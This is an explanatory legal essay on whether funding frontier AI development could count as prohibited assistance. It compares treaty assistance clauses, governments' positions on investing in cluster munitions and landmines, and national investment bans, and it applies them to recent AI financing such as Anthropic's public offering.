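# Could financing frontier AI development count as assisting a prohibited activity?

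## What it means to assist a prohibited activity, and who pays for frontier AI

Disarmament treaties usually forbid more than the weapon itself. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, promises not to make or use chemical weapons, and not to help anyone else do so. Governments and lawyers disagree about how far the promise not to help extends, including whether it covers financing. Some states and many campaigners think that a bank that lends to a bomb maker, or a pension fund that holds its shares, is helping to make bombs.

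The same question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of training them. Several proposals would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), which raises the question of how a ban would treat those who pay for the work. No treaty in force prohibits frontier AI development as such, so paying for it is generally not assistance with a prohibited activity. Narrower rules may still apply, such as a US rule against some investment in Chinese AI. If an AI company commits an ordinary wrong in the course of its business, a victim might also accuse its funders of aiding it.

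### The four questions

Whether a case concerns landmines, a bank loan or a donation to an armed group, the outcome depends on four questions. Is the principal act, meaning the activity being helped, itself forbidden? Whom does the rule bind: states, companies or individuals? How close is the help to the act? What must the helper know or intend?

*The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, is a useful guide to how these work under a weapons treaty. The ICRC is the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, and its interpretations carry weight but don't bind states.

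The treaty must forbid the act being assisted, but nobody needs to have committed that act yet. The ICRC reads the ban on assistance as a separate obligation, so a state violates it by helping even if the recipient never builds a weapon. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor tracks compliance with the treaty. Its *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* adds that the assisted activity must be under way or near in time, not just theoretically possible.

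The recipient does not have to be breaking any law, either. Casey-Maslen (2018), a lawyer then working for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, makes this point in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*. A state party, meaning a state that has joined a treaty and must obey it, may not help another state to develop nuclear weapons, whether or not that other state has joined. France never joined the 2017 treaty, so it does not breach the treaty by keeping warheads, but a state party that helped France to keep them would be in breach. By the same logic, an AI developer in a country that stayed outside a ban might be acting lawfully at home while a state party that funded it was in breach.

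Treaties bind states. The word "anyone" in the newer clauses refers to whoever receives the help, and Human Rights Watch, the advocacy group, read it in 2010 to include armed groups, private companies and individuals. It does not make a bank a party to the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor describes the prohibition as covering funding by private banks and individuals as well as by states, but it reaches private funders only through national law. Article 5 of the 2017 treaty requires each state party to take legal measures, including criminal penalties, against prohibited activities by people under its jurisdiction or on its territory. Until the state has legislated, the prohibition will usually not bind a private investor there.

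The ICRC proposes a "significant contribution" test for how closely help must be connected to the principal act. The help must contribute significantly to that act, or be of a kind that would do so in the normal course of events. It can be indirect, and the act might have happened without it, but remote or minimal help does not count. The ICRC sets no sum or percentage, so each case depends on its facts. Money is hard to judge under this test because it has no fixed use. Ten million dollars in a weapons maker's account may pay for warhead casings or for a new canteen.

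Liability also depends on the helper's state of mind. A purpose standard requires that helpers meant to further the wrong, while a knowledge standard requires only that they knew their help would further it. Most investors want a return rather than the weapon, so the choice of standard alone can decide a case about finance.

When states negotiated the 2017 treaty, Sweden proposed inserting "intentionally" before "assist", but the other states did not accept the change. The ICRC infers that the majority did not want to limit the clause to intent. In its view, the assisting state need only be aware, to a reasonable degree of certainty, that its conduct could contribute significantly to the banned activity. It gives the example of supplying enriched uranium to a country with an active weapons programme, where an observer could infer this awareness from the facts. The record is mixed, however.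 Austria spoke of knowledge during the talks, but declared after the treaty's adoption that the clause concerns measures taken "with the object and purpose of actively supporting" prohibited activities, which is much closer to a purpose standard. Lawyers similarly disagree about whether knowledge is enough under Article 16 of the general rules on state responsibility, which covers one state's help with another's wrongful act.

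### Three legal routes to a funder

An assistance clause is a treaty provision that forbids a state to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty bans. It is the most indirect of the ways the law can apply to someone who finances a banned activity. The state is responsible to other states for its own spending, and perhaps for what it lets its investors do. The clause affects investors only through any national law their government passes to implement it.

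Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping with someone else's wrong, and it applies directly to people and companies. Its most common form is aiding and abetting a crime or a civil wrong, and either a prosecutor or a victim may bring the case. No treaty is necessary, but there must be a principal wrong under the law that the court applies, and whoever brings the case must prove both the help and the required state of mind. A treaty can lead to secondary liability indirectly, because once a country implements it by making it a crime to produce a weapon, the country's ordinary rules on complicity may extend to the financiers. A Canadian senator explained Canada's cluster munitions bill this way in a 2014 speech, which *Explosive Investments* (Graf, 2022) reproduces. The senator said the bill would cover an investment if it was close enough to the making of the munitions and the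 investor had criminal intent.

A legislature can also make financing an offence in its own right, so that a prosecutor need not trace the money to any particular bomb or attack. Laws against terrorist financing work this way. So did a Belgian law of 2007, which according to Human Rights Watch was the first to forbid financial institutions to invest in makers of cluster munitions. Under such laws, legislators rather than courts have to decide how close the link between the money and the harm must be, by settling which companies and kinds of payment the law covers.

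These routes can operate separately. A country could ban its citizens from investing in developers of superintelligence without any treaty, and a treaty with a broad assistance clause could come into force without any private investor facing a penalty.

### The assistance clause from 1968 to 2017

The clause was in use by the 1960s, before most of the treaties that now contain it were written. Graf, a researcher in international law who argues that investing in makers of cluster munitions is unlawful, collected the wording from arms control treaties since 1945. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 obliged its parties to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" the nuclear tests it banned. The 1967 treaty on nuclear weapons in Latin America has similar language. The phrase "assist, encourage, or induce" followed in 1968.

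| Treaty | Words of the clause | Whom a state party may not help | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article I | "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article III | "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" | States, alone or in groups, and international organisations | Making or acquiring the banned agents, weapons and equipment |
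| Chemical Weapons Convention (1992), Article I(1)(d) | "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids to its parties |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997), Article 1(1)(c) | "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids to its parties |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), Article 1(1)(c) | "assist, encourage or induce anyone" | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids to its parties |
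| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 1(1)(e) | "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids to its parties |

The 1968 clause binds only the nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, and it covers only their help to other states. The Biological Weapons Convention extended the duty to every party. Casey-Maslen explains that the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention then widened the class of possible recipients to include individuals and companies. This change matters most for AI because the leading developers are companies, and a clause modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention would not obviously cover a state's payments to one of them.

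The phrase "in any way" appears less consistently. It is in the texts of 1968 and 1972, in a slightly different position, and is missing only from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Casey-Maslen attributes the omission to several NATO members, who wanted to remain free to plan jointly with the United States for the use of cluster munitions. The omission therefore came from a dispute over military operations, so it is weak evidence for or against covering finance. It may not matter much anyway. The ICRC takes the phrase as a sign that the clause is broad and extends to failures to act, while the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor thinks the clause extends to them with or without the phrase.

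Two of the treaties also restrict the recipients of assistance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons may not seek or receive assistance in making them, and the 2017 treaty forbids its parties to seek or receive assistance with anything it bans. Under a similar rule, a state party to an AI ban could not seek foreign money for its own programme.

None of the six assistance clauses mentions money, and governments have disagreed about whether "assist" includes financing.

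### The forms that finance takes

How close a payment is to the principal act depends heavily on its form. The easiest case is earmarked finance, also called project finance, which is money for one named project, such as a loan to build a data centre for training a single model. The contract shows both the link to the activity and the lender's knowledge of it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor treats an earmarked loan or credit line for producing nuclear weapons as unlawful assistance under the 2017 treaty.

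General corporate finance is a harder case, because the company may spend the money on anything it does. With a general loan, the lender at least has a contract, some information about the borrower, and a repayment date, when it must decide whether to lend again. A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. An investor who buys a bond when the company issues it is lending to the company, but one who buys it later pays the previous holder, and the company then owes the debt to the new holder.

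Money paid for shares also reaches the developer only in some cases, as a recent sale shows. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, priced its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the general public. The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company issued 956.4 million of these. Existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million and received the roughly $2 billion paid for them. Everyone paid the same price for the same class of share, and buyers had no practical way of telling whether their money had gone to the company or to existing shareholders. Trading on the Nasdaq exchange began the next day, and the company receives nothing when one investor buys shares from another there.

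Buying a company's shares from another investor still helps the company indirectly. Demand supports the share price, and a high price lets the company raise more money from fewer new shares or pay its staff partly in stock. But that is several steps away from training a model, so an ordinary purchase on an exchange is about the weakest case for assistance under a test of significant contribution. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor likewise accepts that ordinary purchases of shares in nuclear weapons companies are not in themselves illegal under the 2017 treaty.

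However, it makes an exception for a significant shareholding, especially a controlling one, without fixing a percentage. A controlling shareholder contributes votes and a say in what the company does, but may have given the company no money if they bought their shares from earlier investors. Money therefore cannot be the reason for the exception. There are two quantities to measure, the sum that reached the company and the influence the payer acquired, and either can exist without the other.

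Some funders supply computing power. A chipmaker or cloud company may take equity (an ownership stake) in an AI developer in exchange for chips or data-centre time, or may invest cash that the developer then spends on the investor's own machines. A developer can spend cash on rent or lawyers, but computing power it keeps for its own use mostly goes into training or running models, so supplying it is much closer to the prohibited activity than giving the same value in cash. It resembles the ICRC's example of enriched uranium more than a share purchase. The scope of the ban would still matter a great deal, since chips for inference (running a model once it exists) might fall outside a ban on training alone.

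### Who funds frontier AI in late 2026

All of these forms except the plainly earmarked loan show up in the recent finances of three American developers.

Anthropic now raises money from the general public as well as from large private investors. The banks that handled its public offering took up an option on 147 million more new shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares by the closing on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company. Anthropic also sold some $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), a summary of the company's notice. In total, the company received nearly $118 billion of new money in one month, before expenses. In May it had raised $65 billion in a private round.

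Borrowing plays a small part by comparison. Ortutay (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt. That figure excludes whatever the owners of its leased data centres have borrowed. The company had signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months. These commitments were public before trading began, so a buyer of new shares could hardly claim not to know what the money was for.

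OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, and its funders are fewer and larger. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It also reported a partnership with Amazon and a supply of inference computing from Nvidia. OpenAI presented these agreements as accompanying the investment, so the deal was not simply a swap of chips for shares, but two of the three investors were also its suppliers. In November, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

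SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the sale raised $75 billion at first, and a total of $85.7 billion after the banks took up their extra shares. The buyers paid for rockets and satellites as well as AI, and buying a share does not determine how much of the money goes to each.

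Individual contributions vary widely in size. Someone who bought 100 new Anthropic shares in the offering supplied $8,300, roughly one eleven-millionth of what the company received. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, about six million times as much. If training these systems were a prohibited activity, then on almost any reading Amazon's investment would count as a significant contribution and the $8,300 purchase would not. The offering as a whole would also count, even though it consisted of many purchases, some no larger than $8,300. The ICRC's test excludes minimal contributions and has no rule for adding them together.

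## Cluster munitions and landmines: does a ban on assistance cover investment?

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, sometimes hundreds of them, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later, as landmines do. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008 and in force since August 2010, bans the production, stockpiling, transfer and use of these weapons. Much of the legal argument about whether assistance includes investment concerns the convention's assistance clause, Article 1(1)(c).

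Most governments that have taken a position think the ban on assistance covers at least some investments. They differ on which investments it covers and on what the investor must know. About half of the states parties have never taken a public position.

### Why the clause reaches producers in countries that never joined

Factories in the member states no longer make cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported recent evidence of production in China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea, none of which has joined the convention. Disputes about finance therefore nearly always involve an investor in a member state and a company in a non-member state. Switzerland, for example, ratified the convention in 2012, but Graf reports that the banks UBS and Credit Suisse, the pension fund Publica and the Swiss central bank still had millions invested in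 producers some years later.

As under the nuclear ban, the ban on assistance applies even if the treaty does not bind the recipient. The clause forbids help with "any activity prohibited to a State Party", whoever carries it out. Article 16 of the general rules on state responsibility is narrower, because it applies only if the act would be wrongful for both the helper and the state it helps. The treaty does not bind South Korea, so South Korea can make cluster munitions without breaching it. If Switzerland helped, it would breach Article 1(1)(c) but would not be complicit under Article 16.

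Graf does attach a different condition: help with producing the munitions can be unlawful only if somebody actually produces them. The ICRC reads the matching clause in the nuclear ban the other way, so that a state can breach it even if the recipient never builds anything. The difference rarely matters for a company with a working production line, but it would matter a good deal to the backers of a company trying to build something new that might fail.

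### The wording, the context and the purpose

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also take account of how the parties have since applied the treaty. Article 32 lets them consult the drafting history to confirm the result or resolve an ambiguity.

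In ordinary English, "assist" means "help", and money is a common form of help. Graf notes that the Russian text, which has equal authority, uses an everyday verb for helping, in a form that describes a continuing process rather than a completed one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an almost identical clause, and a leading commentary on it by Walter Krutzsch lists "financial resources" among the forms of assistance. A state that paid a factory to make cluster bombs would plainly be assisting.

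Graf then goes much further, arguing that anyone who provides any funding to a producer helps to make the bombs, simply by helping the firm stay in business. But the clause forbids helping someone "to engage in" a banned activity, which is not quite the same as helping a company that engages in it among other things. Figures that Graf takes from the campaign Stop Explosive Investments show the difference. The campaign's total for worldwide investment in producers fell from $43 billion in 2012 to $24 billion in 2013, mainly because Lockheed Martin stopped making cluster munitions. The campaign counted investment in whole companies, so billions of dollars of shares and loans left the total when Lockheed Martin dropped one product, although the shareholders and lenders may have changed nothing. Little of that money can have paid for cluster bombs, since the company mostly makes aircraft, missiles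 and other military equipment.

Graf reads "encourage" and "induce" more narrowly than "assist". Both words imply that the helper expects something to follow, and the French text uses *inciter* ("to incite"). Graf accepts that a bank making a general loan or a fund buying shares is seeking a return, and can't reasonably be said to expect its money to go into cluster munitions. Graf adds that some loan agreements forbid the borrower to spend the money on banned weapons. On this reading, only finance earmarked for cluster munitions would count as encouragement or inducement.

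But later in the same paper, Graf maintains that states which lend to producers or buy their shares know that their money will go into the prohibited production, and that such funding would satisfy even a test of intent. This is hard to reconcile with the passage about banks. If a bank making a general loan does not expect the money to pay for bombs, a government making the same loan on the same terms does not obviously intend the money to be used that way.

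The context gives some support to a broad reading of "assist". Article 1 bans assistance alongside making and using the weapon, and the words "never under any circumstances" apply to all of these bans. Human Rights Watch's *Interpretative Issues and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2013) explains that Article 21 lets member states "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use cluster munitions. The drafters would hardly have needed this provision if "assist" had a narrow meaning, and they wrote no comparable one for banks.

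The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in 2008, does not mention financing the weapon. States had explicitly addressed financing in a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, so the omission may mean that they did not intend the ban on assistance to cover investment. An interpreter could also reasonably conclude that the ban does cover it.

The convention's purpose is "to put an end for all time to the suffering and casualties" that the weapons cause. Graf argues that a treaty with that aim would make little sense if its members could pay for the factories that make them. There is some evidence that investors can influence producers. Two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, stopped making cluster munitions after finishing their last contracts, although the United States had never joined the convention. Graf thinks that pressure on their finances and reputations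 played a part.

However, the argument from purpose sets no clear limit on what counts as assistance. Refusing to sell a bomb maker steel, office furniture or electricity would also hinder production, and hardly anyone thinks the convention requires all of that. The convention's purpose is a good reason to treat finance as a possible form of assistance, but it does not help much in deciding how closely a particular loan or share must be connected to the bombs to count.

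### The drafting history

The negotiators' long argument in Dublin over the assistance clause was about joint military operations. The United States had announced that it would not join the treaty, and its NATO allies feared that their forces would breach the clause by taking part in operations in which American forces used cluster munitions. This concern led to Article 21. Governments still disagree about how much the article allows. By April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch, at least 36 states had said that it does not release them from the ban on assistance, while Australia and Canada thought that it could override the ban.

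Investment never came up in the negotiations. When the conference ended, the Cluster Munition Coalition, the international campaign for the treaty, called on the governments present to declare that the convention banned investment in the weapons, but at first none did. The convention also does not permit reservations, the formal statements by which states opt out of parts of a treaty, so there are none that might show how states understood its clauses when they joined.

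This silence fits either reading, because no government had proposed to include or exclude finance. Copying the clause into a treaty on superintelligence would carry over the same dispute. Negotiators could avoid this by addressing finance explicitly in the text, if they could agree on what to say.

### What governments have said

Governments began to state their views once campaigners asked for them. Human Rights Watch's *Interpretative Issues and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012), an earlier edition of the same fact sheet, counted at least 20 states that regarded investment in production as prohibited assistance, and a year later the count was at least 23. By 2022 Graf had found statements from 40 states, 38 of them supportive.

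Some of these statements are broad. In a letter of February 2009, Lebanon said that the clause prohibits investment in producers and also "investment in any company that provides financing to such entities". On that reading, buying shares in a bank would be unlawful if the bank lent money to a producer of cluster munitions. Ghana told the other parties in 2013 that it considered investment in production "a form of assistance that is banned by the Convention". Montenegro said that "any investment in producers of cluster munitions" contravened the clause, and Peru made a similar interpretive statement in 2017. Colombia referred only to investment "by any government".

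Australia, Canada, France, Norway and the United Kingdom gave more detailed statements, each with conditions. Graf and Stop Explosive Investments' *States banning investments in cluster munitions*, a 2014 compilation by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quote them. The table compares these statements with Lebanon's. Its last column applies each statement to a hypothetical case in which a pension fund makes a general loan to an arms company, knowing that the company makes cluster munitions but not intending to help it make them.

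| State and year | What the government said | The pension fund's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2008 | Investment in producers "may fall within the scope" of the ban; a conviction requires knowledge or gross negligence | Possibly unlawful |
| Lebanon, 2009 | The clause prohibits investment in producers and in those who finance them | Unlawful |
| United Kingdom, 2009 | "the direct financing of cluster munitions would be prohibited" | Probably lawful, unless the money contributes directly to manufacture |
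| France, 2010 | Any financial help, direct or indirect, is assistance if the helper knows about the production or trade | Probably unlawful |
| Australia, 2010 | Investing is an offence "only where that person intends to assist, encourage or induce" production | Lawful |
| Canada, 2012 | The offence covers an investment made "with the knowledge and intention" of helping production | Lawful |

All six governments are on Graf's list of supporters, but they would judge the same loan differently. The French test is demanding for a bank, since a lender that has read a campaign report about a borrower can no longer claim not to have known. Under the Australian test hardly any ordinary investor would be at risk, because people who invest for a return do not usually intend the company to make a particular weapon. The British condition depends more on where the money goes than on what the investor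 knows or intends. A lender might know everything about the company and still meet the condition if the loan went into the company's general funds.

These conditions are weaker evidence about the convention than they look. Five of the six governments were explaining what their own criminal law would cover, and criminal offences generally require some degree of fault even if a treaty does not. The Norwegian ministry, for example, accepted that investment might fall within the convention's ban, but said that a conviction would also depend on the "general requirement of individual guilt" in Norwegian law. A state could therefore believe the convention requires it to stop general loans to producers, while its courts could punish only a lender who knew what the company made.

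Human Rights Watch named Denmark, Germany, Japan and Sweden in both fact sheets as holding the contrary view, that the convention does not prohibit investment in production. Japan's recorded statement is milder, because it does not claim that investment is lawful. Mitsuhiro Kohno, a foreign ministry official, told a meeting in June 2011 that on private finance "it seems there is no clear agreement on the interpretation of the relevant articles". He suggested that each government keep in touch with its own private sector. Sweden's position, in a 2012 parliamentary report, was that the convention did not require a law against investing in producers, though ethical investment strategies were important. Graf's list includes Japan and Sweden but omits Denmark and Germany, so it understates the opposition.

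### Whether this practice settles the meaning

Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, later practice carries full weight only if it establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. Graf adds the 38 supportive statements to the 11 states with laws on investment, compares the total of 49 with the 108 parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and calls this "a clear trend". One of the 49, the Democratic Republic of Congo, has signed that convention but never ratified it, which leaves 48 parties in favour, or 44 per cent. Four were against, and some 56 had expressed no view.

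The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, concluded in 2018 that a state's silence may amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for some reaction. A government whose delegates heard Ghana's statement in 2013, or those of Chad and Montenegro at later meetings, arguably had a reason to object if it disagreed. But many of the supportive statements were made to campaigners rather than to other governments. Croatia answered a questionnaire, Bosnia and Herzegovina sent an email, and a colonel gave the Republic of Congo's view in a telephone interview. Campaigners published these answers, but the silence of dozens of other states is weak evidence that they agreed.

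The statements also show less agreement than their number suggests. Croatia, Hungary, Mexico and Rwanda, among others, declared that the convention prohibits investment in "the production of cluster munitions". That wording fits a loan for a production line, but it is unclear whether it extends to shares in a conglomerate that makes cluster munitions in one of its plants. Malawi, Malta and Montenegro did refer to producers or corporations. The supporters all seem to accept that a state may not knowingly put money into production itself, but they have no common position on less direct investment.

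National laws against investment do not settle whether the convention's ban on assistance covers it. Belgium passed its investment ban in 2007, a year before the convention existed, so the ban was not originally an application of Article 1(1)(c). New Zealand made it an offence to fund production, but the official commentary on its bill acknowledged that the convention does not explicitly prohibit investment. It added only that the bill's own wording on assistance "can be interpreted to cover investing". A parliament may ban investment because it believes a treaty requires it to, or simply because it finds the weapon abhorrent, and a law passed for the second reason is poor evidence of what the treaty means.

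However, outside support for the broad reading has grown. In 2020 the ICRC, which had long avoided the question, used its checklist for implementing the convention to recommend that states prohibit investment as a form of financial assistance.

Legal scholars disagree about how much this proves. In the leading commentary on the convention, Virgil Wiebe, Declan Smyth and Stuart Casey-Maslen concluded in 2010 that there was enough state practice to say the broad reading "cannot be excluded". They expected further practice and legislation to clarify the issue.

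Koningisor, who compared the assistance clauses of four treaties in 2012, was more sceptical. The clauses had no common definition of assistance, and Koningisor thought states had "deliberately and actively preserved the provision's ambiguity", even though their interpretations had broadened over time. This explanation fits the dispute over joint military operations better than it fits finance, at least during the negotiations, because negotiators could hardly have deliberately preserved an ambiguity about something they never discussed. The explanation is more consistent with the later silence of so many parties on finance.

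Graf reads the clause as prohibiting every form of investment in producers. On this reading, a state party must not invest, and it must also stop companies and private investors within its jurisdiction from investing. The main argument is that financial institutions almost never earmark finance for controversial weapons. A clause that covered only earmarked finance would therefore cover almost no investment, and a producer could raise general funds and spend them on the same bombs. Graf also opposes a minimum threshold because investors could keep their holdings just below it.

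Those are good reasons for a legislature to pass a broad ban, but they are less convincing as reasons to read this clause broadly. Even if the clause covered little finance, it would still forbid states to supply components, machinery, technical advice and training. Casey-Maslen, who had earlier favoured a broad reading, rejected the view that the nuclear treaty bans all investment.

The cautious 2010 conclusion still describes the law better than Graf's. A government may reasonably read the clause as covering investment in companies that make cluster munitions, and can cite many other governments that read it this way, but it cannot claim that a government that has never endorsed this reading has already agreed to it. The case for a violation is much stronger when a state knowingly funds the production itself.

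### Norway's shares in a landmine producer

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has the same clause with the words "in any way" added. Norway had to apply that clause to state investments before the cluster munitions treaty existed. Its Petroleum Fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, held shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering. The company made anti-personnel mines, and Singapore had not joined the treaty. In 2002, a government-appointed commission of international law advisers considered whether holding the shares could count as assistance. Graf reproduces the commission's reasoning.

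One possible defence was that the holding was small, since the fund's rules did not allow it to own more than 3 per cent of any company. The commission answered that neither the wording nor the purpose of the treaty supported a minimum amount. Another was that buying existing shares gives a company no new capital. The commission rejected this too, because it thought any investment in a company "can be regarded as a form of support" and the fund's shareholding might lead other states and investors to follow. It added that an investment too modest to "assist" the making of mines would probably still fall under "encourage or induce in any way". The commission concluded that the clause could apply to the shares for as long as the company or its subsidiary went on making the mines. The finance ministry then excluded the company from the fund, which sold its holding.

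The commission and Graf read "encourage" and "induce" in opposite ways. Graf treats them as strict requirements that only earmarked finance can meet, whereas the commission used them to cover anything too small to count as assistance. The commission's reasoning depends heavily on who the investor was. Other investors may well notice when a large state fund buys into a company, but few would notice a private person buying a hundred shares. The commission also relied on the additional words "in any way".

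The opinion has clear limits as a precedent because it was cautious advice to a single government about the state's own money. A treaty binds the state directly in that case, so the question of whether the state must also police private investors does not arise. It is still a considered legal opinion that even a small holding of second-hand shares can breach an assistance clause. Section-by-section commentary on the Mine Ban Treaty covers investment much more briefly. Casey-Maslen noted in a 2005 footnote that assistance would include financing. Belgium, Ireland and Italy have since covered mines and cluster munitions in the same investment laws.

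### Withdrawals and the 2026 review conference

States have begun to leave both treaties. Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect on 6 March 2025. This was the first time any state had left a multilateral humanitarian treaty banning an entire class of weapons, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan (2022-2026)* (2026). Mines Action Canada notes that Lithuania cited national security at a time of rising regional tension. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. But the cluster munitions convention has also gained a member. Vanuatu became its 112th party on 1 March 2026, according to the convention's *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM* (2026).

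A state that leaves the treaty may make the weapon again, but the remaining parties are still barred from helping it. If a Polish company began to produce anti-personnel mines, a Norwegian state fund considering buying its shares would again face the question raised in 2002, whether the investment would count as prohibited assistance. Lithuania's exit does not change Graf's count of supporters, because Lithuania was not among them.

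In September 2026 the parties to the cluster munitions convention held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos. They condemned any use of the weapons by anyone, according to a Cambodian official's account in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a new five-year programme, the Vientiane Capital Action Plan.

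The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026), which the conference presidency circulated in July, mentions investment. Under Action 40, states are "encouraged to consider legislation which address investment in producers of cluster munitions" and of their key components. The accompanying draft declaration, the Convention's *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), repeats the ban on assistance without mentioning investment. Delegates could still change both texts before adopting them, so the July wording is evidence only of what the presidency thought acceptable.

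The draft of Action 40 calls on states to "ensure" by a set deadline that they have full national measures in place, including criminal penalties for prohibited activities and for "assistance in such acts". A further sentence "also" encourages states to think about investment, but sets no deadline. That sentence would have been unnecessary if the parties had agreed that investing in a producer is assistance, because the penalties would already have covered investors. The presidency evidently did not assume such an agreement, 18 years after the convention's adoption.

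The draft would also have the parties count how many of them have "enacted legislation addressing investment in producers". If the adopted plan kept that indicator, governments will report to one another on such legislation through the convention's procedures, and a party that has stayed silent on investment will find it harder to claim that nobody ever raised the issue.

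## National laws that forbid investing in banned weapons

According to Graf, eleven states had laws against investing in cluster munitions by 2022: Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Spain and Switzerland. Their legislators had to settle questions the treaty leaves open, such as which companies count as producers and what an investor must know.

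The most important choice for legislators was whether to ban financing the weapon or financing the company that makes it. If the law covers only the weapon, a bank may still make a general loan to a company that produces cluster bombs among other things. *Banning investments in cluster munitions producers* (Boer and Oosterwijk, 2014) advised legislators to cover the whole company, because companies move money between product lines and a loan for trucks can free other money for bombs. Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Italy did so. Switzerland and Liechtenstein banned only financing the weapon.

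The table compares these six countries' laws. It draws mainly on the Law Library of Congress' *Laws Prohibiting Investments in Controversial Weapons* (2016) and *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018), a Stop Explosive Investments campaign report written for the peace organisation PAX.

| Law | Whom it binds | What breaks the law | Who lists the producers | Penalty |
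|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Everyone | Financing a producer | The government, which had published no list by 2018 | One month to five years in prison, a fine of €100 to €25,000, or both |
| Ireland, 2008 | Bodies that invest ministers' money | Not trying to avoid producers, or keeping shares in them | The state investment fund, for its own use | None |
| Netherlands, 2013 | Financial institutions | Lacking adequate measures to prevent investment in producers | Financial firms and interest groups, at the regulator's request | A fine, normally €500,000 and at most €1 million |
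| Switzerland and Liechtenstein, 2013 | Everyone | Intentionally financing the weapon | Nobody | Up to five years in prison, or a monetary penalty |
| Italy, 2021 | Banks, insurers, pension funds and other financial intermediaries | Financing a producer | Nobody officially | Prison under a 2011 law for cluster munitions; gaps for landmines |

### Belgium's missing list

Belgium amended its arms law in March 2007 to forbid financing any company, Belgian or foreign, that makes, repairs, sells, stores or transports anti-personnel mines or submunitions (the small explosives inside a cluster munition). The ban also covers munitions and armour containing depleted uranium, which no treaty prohibits. Financing means credit, bank guarantees and buying the company's securities "for own account", so buying shares for a client seems to fall outside the definition. Lenders must end existing contracts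 as far as the terms allow.

There are two exceptions. Index funds, which copy a published list of shares or bonds instead of choosing their own, may hold any amount of a producer's securities if the index contains them. The second exception allows finance for a specific project unrelated to the banned weapons, provided the company confirms this in writing. Earmarking a loan for a bomb factory is the clearest case of assistance, but under this exception, earmarking a loan to the same company for an unrelated project can make it legal. Stop Explosive Investments objects that the company can then spend its own money on the weapons.

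The law required the government to publish a list of the producers, any company owning more than half of a producer, and investment funds holding securities in either by May 2008. The government had still not published the list in late 2018, and there is no sign that it has since.

When a senator asked about the delay in 2008, the finance minister replied that the absence of a list "obviously does not prevent the concrete application of the legislation". That is debatable, because the law defines financing as support for "a company on the list", and a defendant could argue that without a list the definition covers no one. Banks also have to work out for themselves which companies are off limits, and two careful banks might disagree.

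### Switzerland and Liechtenstein: financing the weapon

Switzerland added a financing ban to its War Material Act in 2012. The ban took effect in February 2013 and covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Direct financing, which means a loan, gift or similar benefit that pays for developing, making or acquiring one of these weapons, is always illegal. Indirect financing means buying shares, bonds or other investment products from a company that does any of those things. It is illegal only when used to get around the ban on direct financing.

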